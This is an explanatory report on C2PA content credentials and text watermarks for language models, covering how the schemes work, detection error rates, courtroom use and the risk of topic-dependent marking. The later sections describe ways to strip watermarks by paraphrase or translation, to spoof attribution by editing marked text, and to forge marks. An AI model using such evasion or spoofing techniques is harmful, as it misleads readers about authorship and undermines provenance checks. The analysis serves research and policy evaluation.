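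In the opposite case, a synthetic picture carries a credential that describes it as a photograph. Extra detail in the credential does not help, because the detail is false. Defence against this depends on how well manufacturers protect their signing keys and how quickly C2PA withdraws trust from misused certificates.

Unsigned metadata can mislead too, for instance when someone changes the date on an old disaster photo to make it look recent. Young and colleagues worried that legislation might make this worse. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications". They pointed out that this wording could cover ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit.

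The researchers recommended that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. This would prevent some false accusations, but the tools would have no result to show for much honest material, including recordings from witnesses to human rights abuses who lack the right equipment. The researchers expected people to become more suspicious of such material as credentials spread. If that happened, they thought tools might also need to indicate when they could not establish a file's origin.

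### Neutral about messages

C2PA's guiding principles state that its specifications "SHOULD NOT" judge provenance data "good" or "bad", and limit them to checking that the data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering. In technical standards, "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for good reasons. The principles use the stricter "MUST NOT" elsewhere, for example to stop specifications from requiring anyone's identity.

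A simple test is to change only the message. If two residents use the same model of camera, one to photograph a leaflet for the harvest plan and the other to photograph a leaflet against it, both pictures should get the same result. The standard follows its principle in this respect, because the checker compares hashes and certificates and cannot read the leaflets.

The choice of what to record is less neutral. An editor may remove a thumbnail or a location from an earlier manifest but not the list of actions, so C2PA evidently considers the editing history more important to readers. In version 2.0 it also dropped a standard assertion for endorsements. These decisions affect what readers learn about a picture, but they apply to every picture and do not favour one side of a dispute.

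The word "trusted" is harder to reconcile with the principle, because it describes a certificate but readers may well take it as a judgement on the picture. Two identical photographs with valid signatures can receive different results because only one signer's certificate comes from an authority on the list.

### Who gets onto the trust list

The list names certificate authorities, companies that check applicants and issue signing certificates. A camera maker gets its certificates from one of these authorities, and photographers depend on the camera maker. C2PA previously ran an interim list, which kept unknown signers from appearing as valid on its Verify website. It announced that it would freeze this list on 1 January 2026. Existing certificates would work until they expired, and content signed while they were valid would still count as valid under the older trust rules. C2PA encouraged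 software makers to distinguish these credentials from those under the new list.

C2PA manages the new list through its conformance programme, which tests products and certificate authorities against its rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the programme had a soft launch in June 2025 and is open to software developers, device makers and certificate authorities. Certificate authorities must meet a published certificate policy, according to the white paper. Companies that make signing or checking products must enter a legal agreement with C2PA and provide evidence that their products conform. Products that create credentials must also meet security requirements, and their certificates record the level of security they have reached. C2PA publishes the names of the products it accepts.

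The specification advises software to warn when a signer's certificate is not on the list, but lets the signing go ahead. A checker can then find the manifest valid, though not trusted, and confirm that the picture has not changed. Platforms decide what readers see, and those that follow the advice to show only high-confidence results may not show this one.

Critics can reasonably call this gatekeeping. As Katz points out, companies that sell signing tools help choose the trusted signers. Sony, for example, sells a camera authentication service and, as of December 2026, co-chairs the C2PA steering committee. A small rival therefore needs the approval of a body that one of its competitors helps lead. The Stationers' Company also combined a register with its members' commercial interests, although, unlike C2PA, it could seize books.

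C2PA answers that any organisation running a certificate authority can join if it meets the published requirements, which concern security, not opinions. This largely meets the objection that the Supreme Court raised in the Lakewood case, where the mayor could refuse a permit without fixed standards, because an applicant can read C2PA's criteria in advance and compare a refusal with them. However, the white paper states that a qualifying authority "can be included", which is weaker than a right to inclusion.

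The specification also allows checking software to use its own list, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps one for verified news publishers that includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In September 2026, Apple published the design of a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs photographs under Apple's own signature, outside the C2PA trust system. So C2PA has no monopoly, but few publishers could get their own signatures widely accepted the way Apple might. Apple's users depend on the decisions of one company instead of a coalition.

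Even with published criteria and no favouritism, a strict security threshold would exclude some honest people because of the equipment they use. Young and colleagues found that current phones can give fairly good evidence that nobody has tampered with the signing software, but such evidence is very hard to get from a personal computer that its owner fully controls. C2PA's principles require that the standard can work on older and cheaper phones, but signing on those phones is of limited value if platforms hide credentials with low security levels.

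For now, a signer whom C2PA does not recognise can still publish, but without a mark of trust. A law could require a "trusted" credential for some kinds of publication. Meeting the certificate policy would then become a condition of lawful speech, even though C2PA wrote the policy to keep signing keys secure. A legislature that wants to rely on credentials can reduce this risk by accepting other trust lists and not penalising material that has no credential.

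## What a text watermark records

Unlike a content credential, a text watermark survives retyping. It is evidence that a particular AI model chose many of the words. The method Google published and Anthropic has adapted records nothing about the author, the prompt or the subject.

### How a key replaces chance

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, called a logit, which depends on the prompt and the text so far. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

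p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i))

Here l(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To adapt an example from Anthropic, after "The weather today was cold and" a model might give "grey" a probability of 75% and "overcast" 25%. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely token, leaving no randomness for a watermark to use.

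Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed. In a watermark, the secret key and the last few tokens determine this seed. A detector with the key can recompute every seed and check the tokens against the resulting numbers, without the prompt or the model.

### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an early scheme that is still the easiest to follow. The software takes four steps before each new token.

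1. It computes a hash of the previous token and uses it as the seed.
2. It splits the vocabulary at random into a "green list", which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a "red list", which holds the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" were equally likely and only "overcast" was green, its probability would rise from 50% to 88%. The effect is much smaller where one word is almost certain. If "Obama" had a 99% chance of following "Barack", it would still appear about 93% of the time even if it were red and every alternative were green. A simpler version of the scheme banned red tokens outright, which could have made the name impossible to write.

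To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. It then computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the passage in tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how far the count exceeds chance.

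Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, 90 of them green, and γ is 0.25. Chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. This is well above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. If a 25-token passage has the same 45% share of green tokens, z is only about 2.3. Unmarked text would score that high about once in a hundred tries, far too often to justify an accusation. The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent. Text that repeats a phrase that happens to be green could score highly by accident, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended counting a repeated phrase only once.

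### Leaving the averages alone

The green list marks text by making some words more common than they would otherwise be. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, had proposed an alternative that keeps the model's probabilities and replaces only the random draw.

If several tokens are equally likely, the software computes a number for each from the key and the recent tokens, and picks the token with the highest number. If their probabilities differ, it picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability and r is its computed number, between 0 and 1. Suppose "grey" (p = 0.75) receives 0.6 and "overcast" (p = 0.25) receives 0.9. Their values are about 0.51 and 0.66, so the software picks "overcast". Over many different seeds, it still picks "grey" three times in four. The chosen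 tokens tend to have high values of r, so someone with the key can add up these numbers for a whole passage and check whether the total is improbably large.

Aaronson also considered having OpenAI store everything its models wrote and search the store on request. Searches could reveal what other people had used the system for, and would struggle with text that any model would probably produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. A watermark avoids the privacy problem because nobody has to keep the text. OpenAI built a watermarking prototype but did not release it. In the August 2026 blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson attributes this mostly to its leaders' fear of losing customers to rivals that did not watermark.

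Keeping the probabilities at each step does not remove every bias. If the same few tokens appear again, the software uses the same seed and favours the same next word. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) argued that Aaronson's scheme and the green list both systematically biased a model's output, and that a reader could notice the bias for some prompts.

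SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking scheme, partly addresses this problem. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how each seed was computed from the key and the last four tokens. If the same four tokens had already been used to compute a seed within a response, the software made an ordinary random draw instead.

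SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token may appear several times. The seed determines each token's score, 0 or 1, in each round. The candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher score advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Their detector averages the scores of all tokens across all rounds. This average should be about one half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

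A single round with "grey" at 75% and "overcast" at 25% shows why the average probabilities stay the same.

| Keyed scores | How often this happens | Chance that "grey" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both words have the same score | Half the time | 75% |
| Only "grey" scores 1 | A quarter of the time | 93.75% |
| Only "overcast" scores 1 | A quarter of the time | 56.25% |

In the second row, "overcast" can win only if both candidates are "overcast", which happens one time in sixteen. In the third, "grey" can win only if both are "grey", which happens nine times in sixteen. The chance that "grey" wins averages exactly 75% over all the rows. Matches between more than two candidates produce a stronger mark but change the average probabilities, and Dathathri and colleagues found that they reduce quality somewhat.

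### What the companies do

Google announced its text watermark in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024) and has used it in the Gemini chatbot since that year. It has also released the code (InfoQ, 2026), so other developers can add the mark to their own models.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Models launched in the EU from 2 August carry the watermark from the start, and the company has been adding it to older ones. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The mark covers the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own products, and Claude on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may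 be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or related settings.

Users cannot switch the watermark off. Anthropic introduced it to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. A leaflet that someone in Brazil writes with Claude is therefore marked too.

In October 2026, OpenAI began adding a watermark called textGrain to eligible output from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, and developers anywhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). The company was more cautious about text than about images and audio, which it had marked earlier. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice as providers,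 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, but the code accepts watermarking as only one of several techniques.

According to Anthropic, a detected watermark means only that Claude probably wrote or heavily edited the text. A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text, and Anthropic's key cannot detect another company's watermark.

### Opposite opinions under the same key

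Suppose two residents of the farming district ask Claude for leaflets, one supporting the harvest plan and one attacking it. The software computes the seed from the key and the preceding tokens, which it treats as meaningless numbers. A tournament between "wise" and "sensible" in the first leaflet therefore works the same way as one between "rash" and "reckless" in the second. If the two leaflets are equally long and leave the model equally free in its wording, their watermarks should be equally strong on average. SynthID-Text thus passes the test in which only the message changes, as C2PA's signature check did for photographs of the two leaflets.

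However, a watermark is fainter when the model has less freedom in its wording. If the supporter's leaflet mostly quotes the plan and its figures while the opponent's argues in free prose, a detector is more likely to miss the supporter's. Developers could also cause such a difference by training a model to give one standard answer on a sensitive subject, since Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can narrow a model's choices. The standard answer would then be more faintly marked than freer replies. Such differences come from the form of the text, but in a particular dispute they could coincide with differences of opinion.

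The equality also holds only on average. With a fixed key, the phrase "the harvest plan is" might always produce the same seed, and that seed might favour "wise" over "rash" for every user whose leaflet contains the phrase. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for this kind of fixed preference in Claude without having the key. Desyatirikov asked the model to copy out a 40-digit number, of which only the last digit varied, and then finish the sentence with one of four fruits at random. On Claude Fable 5.1, which was watermarked, the average share of answers naming the fruit the model chose most often differed by up to 57 percentage points between final digits. The spread was 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, which were not yet watermarked. After Anthropic watermarked Sonnet 5, its spread rose to 47 points, and its pattern closely resembled Fable's.

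The evidence is not conclusive. Desyatirikov's planned test counted as inconclusive because Fable refused some numbers far more often than others. An open model without a watermark produced a 59-point spread in a similar test, and Haiku 4.5 showed almost no change after Anthropic watermarked it. Desyatirikov still thought a keyed watermark was the most likely explanation, mainly because of the change in Sonnet 5.

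A key's fixed word preferences are unlikely to add up to a political bias. A key that makes "wise" more likely after one phrase may make "rash" more likely after the next. Someone at the company could in principle try many keys until one favoured a chosen word after a chosen phrase, but if the seed depends on four tokens, the preference will probably disappear if any of them changes. Changing Claude's training or instructions would be a far more effective way to make it support the plan.

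### Faint marks and borrowed ideas

A watermark needs places where more than one word could come next, and some writing has few of them. Anthropic gives the example of the phrase "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", after which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Set phrases, sums and legal formulas also leave little choice of words. Short passages are difficult even when the wording is free, as the 25-token example showed.

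Computer code is often short and predictable. Aaronson argued that most code should still leave enough freedom for a watermark, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing or write a+b as b+a. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, found much less freedom in practice. They used SynthID-Text to mark the output of two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 364 programming problems. Their detector scored only 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. These were small models and short programs, so longer code might carry a stronger signal.

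Editing can put a watermark on text that expresses a person's own ideas. Proofreading should leave little trace if Claude changes only a few commas and spellings, but people often get more rewriting than they expected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press offices that asking Claude to clean up or translate a statement drafted by a person could put a mark on it.

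Translation shows most clearly that a watermark records the source of the wording rather than the source of the ideas. If a resident writes a leaflet in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word and the leaflet can carry a full watermark, but the argument, the evidence and the order of the points are still the resident's. A leaflet that Claude invented from nothing at a neighbour's request would carry the same kind of mark. A rule that treated both leaflets as "AI opinions" would be based on a misreading of the watermark, and it would do the most harm to people who do not write easily in the local language. Conversely, a person who takes an argument from Claude and puts it entirely in their own words leaves no watermark.

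### Effects on quality and content

The technology blogger John Gruber doubted that anyone could hide a detectable signal in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that there is no original text for the watermark to spoil, since the model could always have produced any of a vast number of versions. This is a good answer to the objection that watermarked wording must be worse, but measurements are still needed to show whether a particular product works as described.

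In the largest test, reported by Dathathri and colleagues, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

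These results make a large loss of quality very unlikely for the version of SynthID-Text that Google tested. But Google ran the live experiment itself and published only totals, which could hide a problem confined to one kind of request. Anthropic says it saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests, but its announcement gives no figures.

Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the method, though not on Claude or Gemini. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed, and another unmarked answer from a different seed. They could then judge the watermark against the normal variation between two unmarked answers.

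| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Share of comparisons won by marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that worked, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a third model judged the comparisons. Marked and unmarked answers were also about as similar in meaning as two unmarked ones. For prose, then, the watermark made no more difference than generating the answer again. For code, Llama did about three percentage points worse with the watermark, a small but probably real difference, since its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

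Desyatirikov cites studies in which other watermarking schemes made models less useful or worse at following instructions. One study found changes in alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intended, and the direction of the change depended on the model. That finding is the most relevant to critics who fear that watermarks affect what a model will say. The user ratings and perplexity scores for SynthID-Text would probably not reveal a small shift in how often a model takes one side of a dispute. To detect such a shift, researchers would need to ask a model the same contested questions many times, with and without the watermark, and compare the positions it took.

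SynthID-Text has one acknowledged effect on content. It makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Dathathri and colleagues accepted this loss of variety in the version they tested. If hundreds of residents used the same prompt to request a leaflet, their leaflets might resemble one another slightly more than they would without the watermark. Storing seeds from earlier responses can reduce the effect, but this weakens detection and requires more computing.

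### Watermarks that depend on meaning or topic

Paraphrasing can remove a token watermark, so researchers have tried attaching the signal to a text's meaning. In these semantic watermarks, unlike in token watermarks, how the key is applied depends on what a sentence says.

Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) describe a simple version in *SEMFIELD*. A separate program turns each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The secret key defines a random direction in the space of embeddings. The model drafts up to 64 versions of its next sentence, and the software keeps the one that brings the whole document closest to the key's direction. To detect the mark, the software adds up the embeddings of all the sentences and measures how closely the total matches that direction.

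Suppose the 64 drafts include both "The plan will protect small farms" and "The plan will ruin small farms". A token watermark would favour "protect" or "ruin" arbitrarily, and might favour the opposite word in the next phrase. A semantic watermark gives similar meanings similar scores, so a key that favours the first sentence may well favour other positive sentences about the plan in every document it marks. Even a random key, with no political purpose, could consistently favour one side. A provider could also test which directions favour one side and choose the key accordingly, using a tool for recording provenance to control viewpoint.

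This danger is an inference from the design, and nobody has shown it in a deployed product. Gumma and colleagues tested three small models on 500 news articles and found the marked text about as fluent and natural as text from competing schemes. Those measures do not cover political slant. The severity of the problem would depend on how much the drafts disagree and how clearly the embeddings separate the two sides. An independent check for slant would be sensible before anyone used such a scheme for public debate.

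A provider could make even an ordinary token watermark depend on topic, because it controls the software that draws each token. It could run a classifier on every prompt and apply the watermark only for certain subjects. Researchers have already published selective schemes with more innocent aims. Some leave predictable tokens unmarked to avoid damaging code. Gumma and colleagues describe another, SIR, which learns to favour similar words after passages with similar meanings, so the favoured words depend partly on the subject.

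A switch of this kind would change what the watermark records. If a chatbot marked only text about the harvest plan, anyone who detected the mark would also learn the text's subject, and the decision to mark would be content-based even though the key still did not depend on meaning. If it marked only criticism of the plan, a platform that hid all marked text would suppress one side while appearing to apply a neutral rule about AI.

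Outsiders cannot easily rule out a hidden rule that marks text differently depending on its topic. Nemecek and colleagues note that providers do not disclose whether they switch the mark off for predictable text, or for how much of their output. They recommend publishing that share for each type of content. Outsiders also struggle to test for a mark without a detector. Desyatirikov's first ten attempts found no watermark in a Claude model that Anthropic had said was marked. With a detector that reports scores, an auditor could ask a model for texts arguing both sides of many subjects, then compare the strength of the marks. The texts would need similar lengths and similar freedom of wording, or the auditor might mistake an ordinary difference in style for a rule about topics.

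## How much a detected or missing watermark proves

A watermark detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of marked texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other. Two studies of SynthID-Text from the summer of 2026 report very different results.

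### Two tests of one watermark

Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, used a small open model to write watermarked 200-token continuations of web pages. They set the detection threshold so that about 1% of human-written English texts would exceed it. The detector caught 99.9% of the watermarked texts, 35.1% after GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased them, and only 1.6% after translation into German. Translation had removed practically the whole signal, since the detector should flag about 1% of texts that carry no watermark.

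A month later, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* whether a court could rely on such a detector. Their detector caught only a fifth of the unaltered watermarked texts.

| | Schäfer and colleagues | Tamim and Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of texts | 200 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Untouched marked texts | 500 in each of three runs | 30 |
| Threshold | Set from the scores of unmarked texts | Fixed in advance, with an "uncertain" band |
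| Caught when untouched | 99.9% | 20% |
| Caught after paraphrase | 35.1% | 1 of 59 paraphrases of texts caught earlier |
| False positives | 1% by design | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Text length probably explains much of the gap. The green-list example scored 6.5 on 200 tokens. With the same share of green tokens, a 50-token text would score 3.3, below the threshold of 4. SynthID-Text averages different numbers, but longer texts also give it more evidence.

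The fixed threshold made matters worse. Unmarked text should average 0.5, and Tamim and Khan's detector flagged only texts that scored above 0.53. With the usual 30 scores per token, the standard deviation for an unmarked 50-token text would be about 0.013 even if all the scores were independent. The threshold was therefore little more than two standard deviations above chance, close enough for some human texts to cross it. For a 200-token text, it would be more than four standard deviations above chance. Most marked texts also scored too low to be flagged. All 24 that the detector missed fell in the uncertain band, so it gave no verdict on them rather than calling them human.

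The second study is also small. Its 59 paraphrases came from the six texts that the detector had caught, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of texts missed runs from 63% to 91%. Tamim and Khan report that moving the threshold by 10%, or 0.05, would change 93.6% of verdicts. Nearly all the scores lay within 0.07 of one another, so this was a large shift relative to their spread, and the result is less alarming than it sounds.

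United Nations University points out that the EU code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens from its marking rules, so the code would not require a mark on the passages Tamim and Khan tested. Their result is still a useful warning to anyone considering running a detector on social media posts, which are often that short. Both studies used an open-source version of SynthID-Text, so neither tested Google's own system or Anthropic's.

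### Gentle edits, heavy rewriting and newer schemes

A third study, *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much higher figures for paraphrased text. SynthID-Text survived paraphrasing in 85% to 91% of cases, also at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers scored up to 300 tokens and used a milder paraphraser, which changed either the wording or the word order in each test. They also computed each seed from one preceding token, rather than the three that Schäfer and colleagues used, so each edit disturbed fewer seeds.

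Feng and colleagues detected 94% to 96% of watermarked texts even after translation from English into French and back. This is compatible with the German result, because a text translated back into English recovers much of its original wording, while a German text shares few tokens with the English one. Jonas Geiping, who helped design the green-list scheme, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, but that light paraphrasing will not remove it from a long document.

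Semantic schemes, which tie the watermark partly to the text's meaning, survive more changes to the text. Schäfer and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with several of these schemes, including their own, DEW. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the marked text, minus the share in which it preferred unmarked text.

| Scheme | Untouched | Paraphrased | In German | Net preference |
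|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 35.1% | 1.6% | −0.2 points |
| SIR | 98.7% | 73.3% | 32.1% | −26.1 points |
| ATW | 100% | 71.3% | 2.0% | −4.8 points |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | −10.8 points |

DEW survives translation best because it gives similar scores to words with similar meanings, whatever the language. However, the judge rated its prose lower, and a provider with paying customers may care more about prose quality than about whether the watermark survives translation into German.

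*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) watermarks whole sentences instead of words. When GPT-4.1-mini rewrote marked texts to avoid their original words and phrases, the detector still caught 73% to 90% of them, compared with 10% to 25% for SynthID-Text. On unaltered text it caught 94% to 99%, slightly less than SynthID-Text. The model writes many candidate sentences and discards most of them, so it produces about 47 tokens for each token the reader sees. A company with millions of users would need a strong reason to adopt a method that requires so much extra computation.

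Huo and colleagues also reduce the risk that a semantic mark will favour one side of a dispute. Their software randomly chooses, for each response, which side of each semantic direction to favour, so a fixed slant across all responses should be unlikely. A single leaflet might still favour one side.

### What a flag means when few texts are marked

Suppose the farming council collects 10,000 texts, of which 5% are paraphrases of a watermarked model's output and the rest are written by humans. Its detector has the 35.1% true positive rate and 1% false positive rate that Schäfer and colleagues measured. It flags about 176 of the 500 paraphrases and 95 of the 9,500 human texts. Even with a 1% false positive rate, only about 65% of its flags are correct.

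| | 5% from the model | 30% from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the model | 500 | 3,000 |
| Right flags | 176 | 1,053 |
| Wrong flags | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 94% |
| Texts without a flag | 9,729 | 8,877 |
| Of these, from the model | 324 (3.3%) | 1,947 (22%) |

The same detector's flags are far more likely to be correct in the second column only because the model wrote a larger share of the texts. An official who does not know that share cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

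The general formula uses the likelihood ratio, Λ, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If P is the share of texts that come from the model, the probability that a flag is right is

ΛP / (ΛP + 1 − P)

Here Λ is 35.1. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) gives the example of a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, for which Λ is 99. If 5% of the texts came from the model, only 84% of even that detector's flags would be correct.

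The 1% false-positive rate is also the least certain number in this calculation. Schäfer and colleagues set it using ordinary English text and warn that it may not hold for paraphrased or translated text. If the council's detector had Tamim and Khan's false-positive rate of 5.4% instead, it would wrongly flag 513 people's texts, and only about a quarter of its flags would be right. Repeated checks also increase the risk. A resident who writes 50 leaflets without AI, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has about a 40% chance of at least one.

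A council could raise the threshold until false positives almost disappeared, and for a long text this may be sensible, but it would then miss more paraphrased texts. United Nations University argues that false positives on human writing are less likely than people assume, because only a small share of all plausible texts fit a particular key. That is a good reason to expect keyed watermarks to be fairer than software that looks for typical AI phrasing, since a person may well write like a chatbot but can match a secret key only by luck.

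A missing flag is very weak evidence that the model didn't write a text. It lowers the chance that the model wrote it from 5% to 3.3% in the first column, and from 30% to 22% in the second. It would be much stronger evidence if the council knew that the text was long and unedited, because the detector misses only about one such text in a thousand, but the council seldom knows this. Even if it did, it could rule out only that one model. The writer might have used a competitor's chatbot, or a model on a home computer, where users can usually switch the watermark off.

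Nobody outside Anthropic can yet do this calculation properly for Claude. The company's public explanations give no error rates, and most people cannot test a text for the mark themselves, as Stellman points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", partly because someone may have edited the text or mixed it with other material after Claude wrote it.

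### Watermarks in court

American federal judges often assess scientific evidence by five factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case: whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. Tamim and Khan concluded that SynthID-Text and two older watermarks met the factors for testing and review but not those for error rates and standards, and that researchers accepted them but forensic examiners did not.

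The finding on error rates is the most persuasive, even though the study used short texts. The rate changes with length, model, language and editing, and an expert witness usually cannot know how much a disputed text has been edited. In the same study, one watermark qualified as "conditionally" ready on a scorecard designed for courts, although its detector had missed 83% of unedited texts. A law that certifies detectors by adding up points could approve a similarly unreliable one.

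Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva are more optimistic. They separate whether a court may hear the evidence from how much weight it deserves, and suggest requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 for the court to hear it. They tested their framework on images, audio and video, but the threshold can be tried on text. Schäfer and colleagues' figures for paraphrased text meet it with a ratio of about 35, while Tamim and Khan's 20% and 5.4% give a ratio of less than 4. Whether a court heard the evidence could therefore depend on which study's test it considered closer to the document in dispute.

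Even a reliable detection would often not settle the main question. A defendant who used Claude as a translator could accept the result and still deny inventing the claims. In a defamation or fraud case, what the text says and who published it matter more than which tool produced it.

### When the mark survives and the meaning does not

Spoofing makes a text appear to come from a source that did not produce it. An attacker can do this without forging a watermark, by changing a few important words in text that already carries one. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a watermarked passage that praises a prize-winner as a "problem-solver" and is altered to call her a "troublemaker" of "questionable character". The changes lowered the share of green words only from 95% to 85%, so the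 watermark was still easy to detect.

The detection is correct, since the model wrote most of those words. But a reader who learns that the passage carries a company's watermark may blame the company for the insult. If an opponent of the harvest plan altered the farmers' union's leaflet in this way, a check would still link the altered version to the union's chatbot.

The two purposes of a watermark conflict, whichever product is used. To trace text that people copy and edit, a watermark has to survive changes, but to show that nobody has tampered with the text, it has to break when someone changes it. A mark that disappeared whenever someone corrected a comma would prevent the false attribution but be useless for tracing. Liu and colleagues try to separate harmless edits from harmful ones by training a program to respond to reversals of meaning but not to paraphrases. Somebody must then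 decide which edits count as harmful, and that choice depends on content.

In August 2026 Feng and colleagues proposed putting two signals into the same words. The robust signal computes each seed from the token just before it, so it recovers soon after an edit. The fragile signal uses the whole preceding text, so changing one early word disturbs every seed that follows. The detector can then give three answers:

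- both signals are strong, so the text is intact;
- only the robust signal is strong, so somebody has altered marked text;
- the robust signal is weak, so the detector finds no watermark.

In tests on two small models, the design flagged 89.5% to 100% of texts altered by random word changes or by edits that reversed their sentiment, at a 1% false alarm rate. The best single-signal watermark flagged 23.1%. The robust signal survived paraphrasing in 79% to 92% of cases, depending on the setting. Giving the robust signal a larger share of the watermark improved tracing but slightly weakened tamper detection.

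This improves on having to choose one property, but the second answer is easy to misread. The detector cannot distinguish a corrected spelling from a reversed argument, since both change the preceding text. A newspaper that accurately quoted the second half of a leaflet would probably also get the "altered" result, because the opening words would be missing. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite weakness, which is that an edit in the last few words disturbs very little, though a "not" there can matter a great deal.

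Attackers may also try to forge a watermark from scratch by studying many marked texts. Schäfer and colleagues ran one such attack against their own scheme, DEW, and the detector accepted 2.5% of the forgeries and 97% of the genuine texts. They caution that the attack was not designed for DEW and that a better one might succeed.

### The impossibility argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued that no watermark can withstand every determined attacker. They imagined an attacker who can make small changes to a watermarked text and judge whether the result is still a good answer to the original prompt. The attacker keeps the good versions and goes on changing them. After enough changes, the text is effectively a random choice from all the good answers and no longer depends on the watermarked original. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag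 good answers in general, including unmarked ones.

The proof assumes that the small changes preserve quality often enough, that a chain of them can reach the other good answers, and that the attacker can judge quality reliably. The argument is interesting only if the attacker's own model is weaker than the watermarked one, since an attacker with an equally good model could use it to write a fresh answer.

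The time the attack needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − g), where g is close to 1 if the edited text continues to depend on the original for many steps. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.999 makes this factor a hundred times larger. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that the final text need not mean the same as the original. A change in meaning rules out the attack for someone who wants to disguise the source of a particular argument, though not for someone who wants any competent essay on farming.

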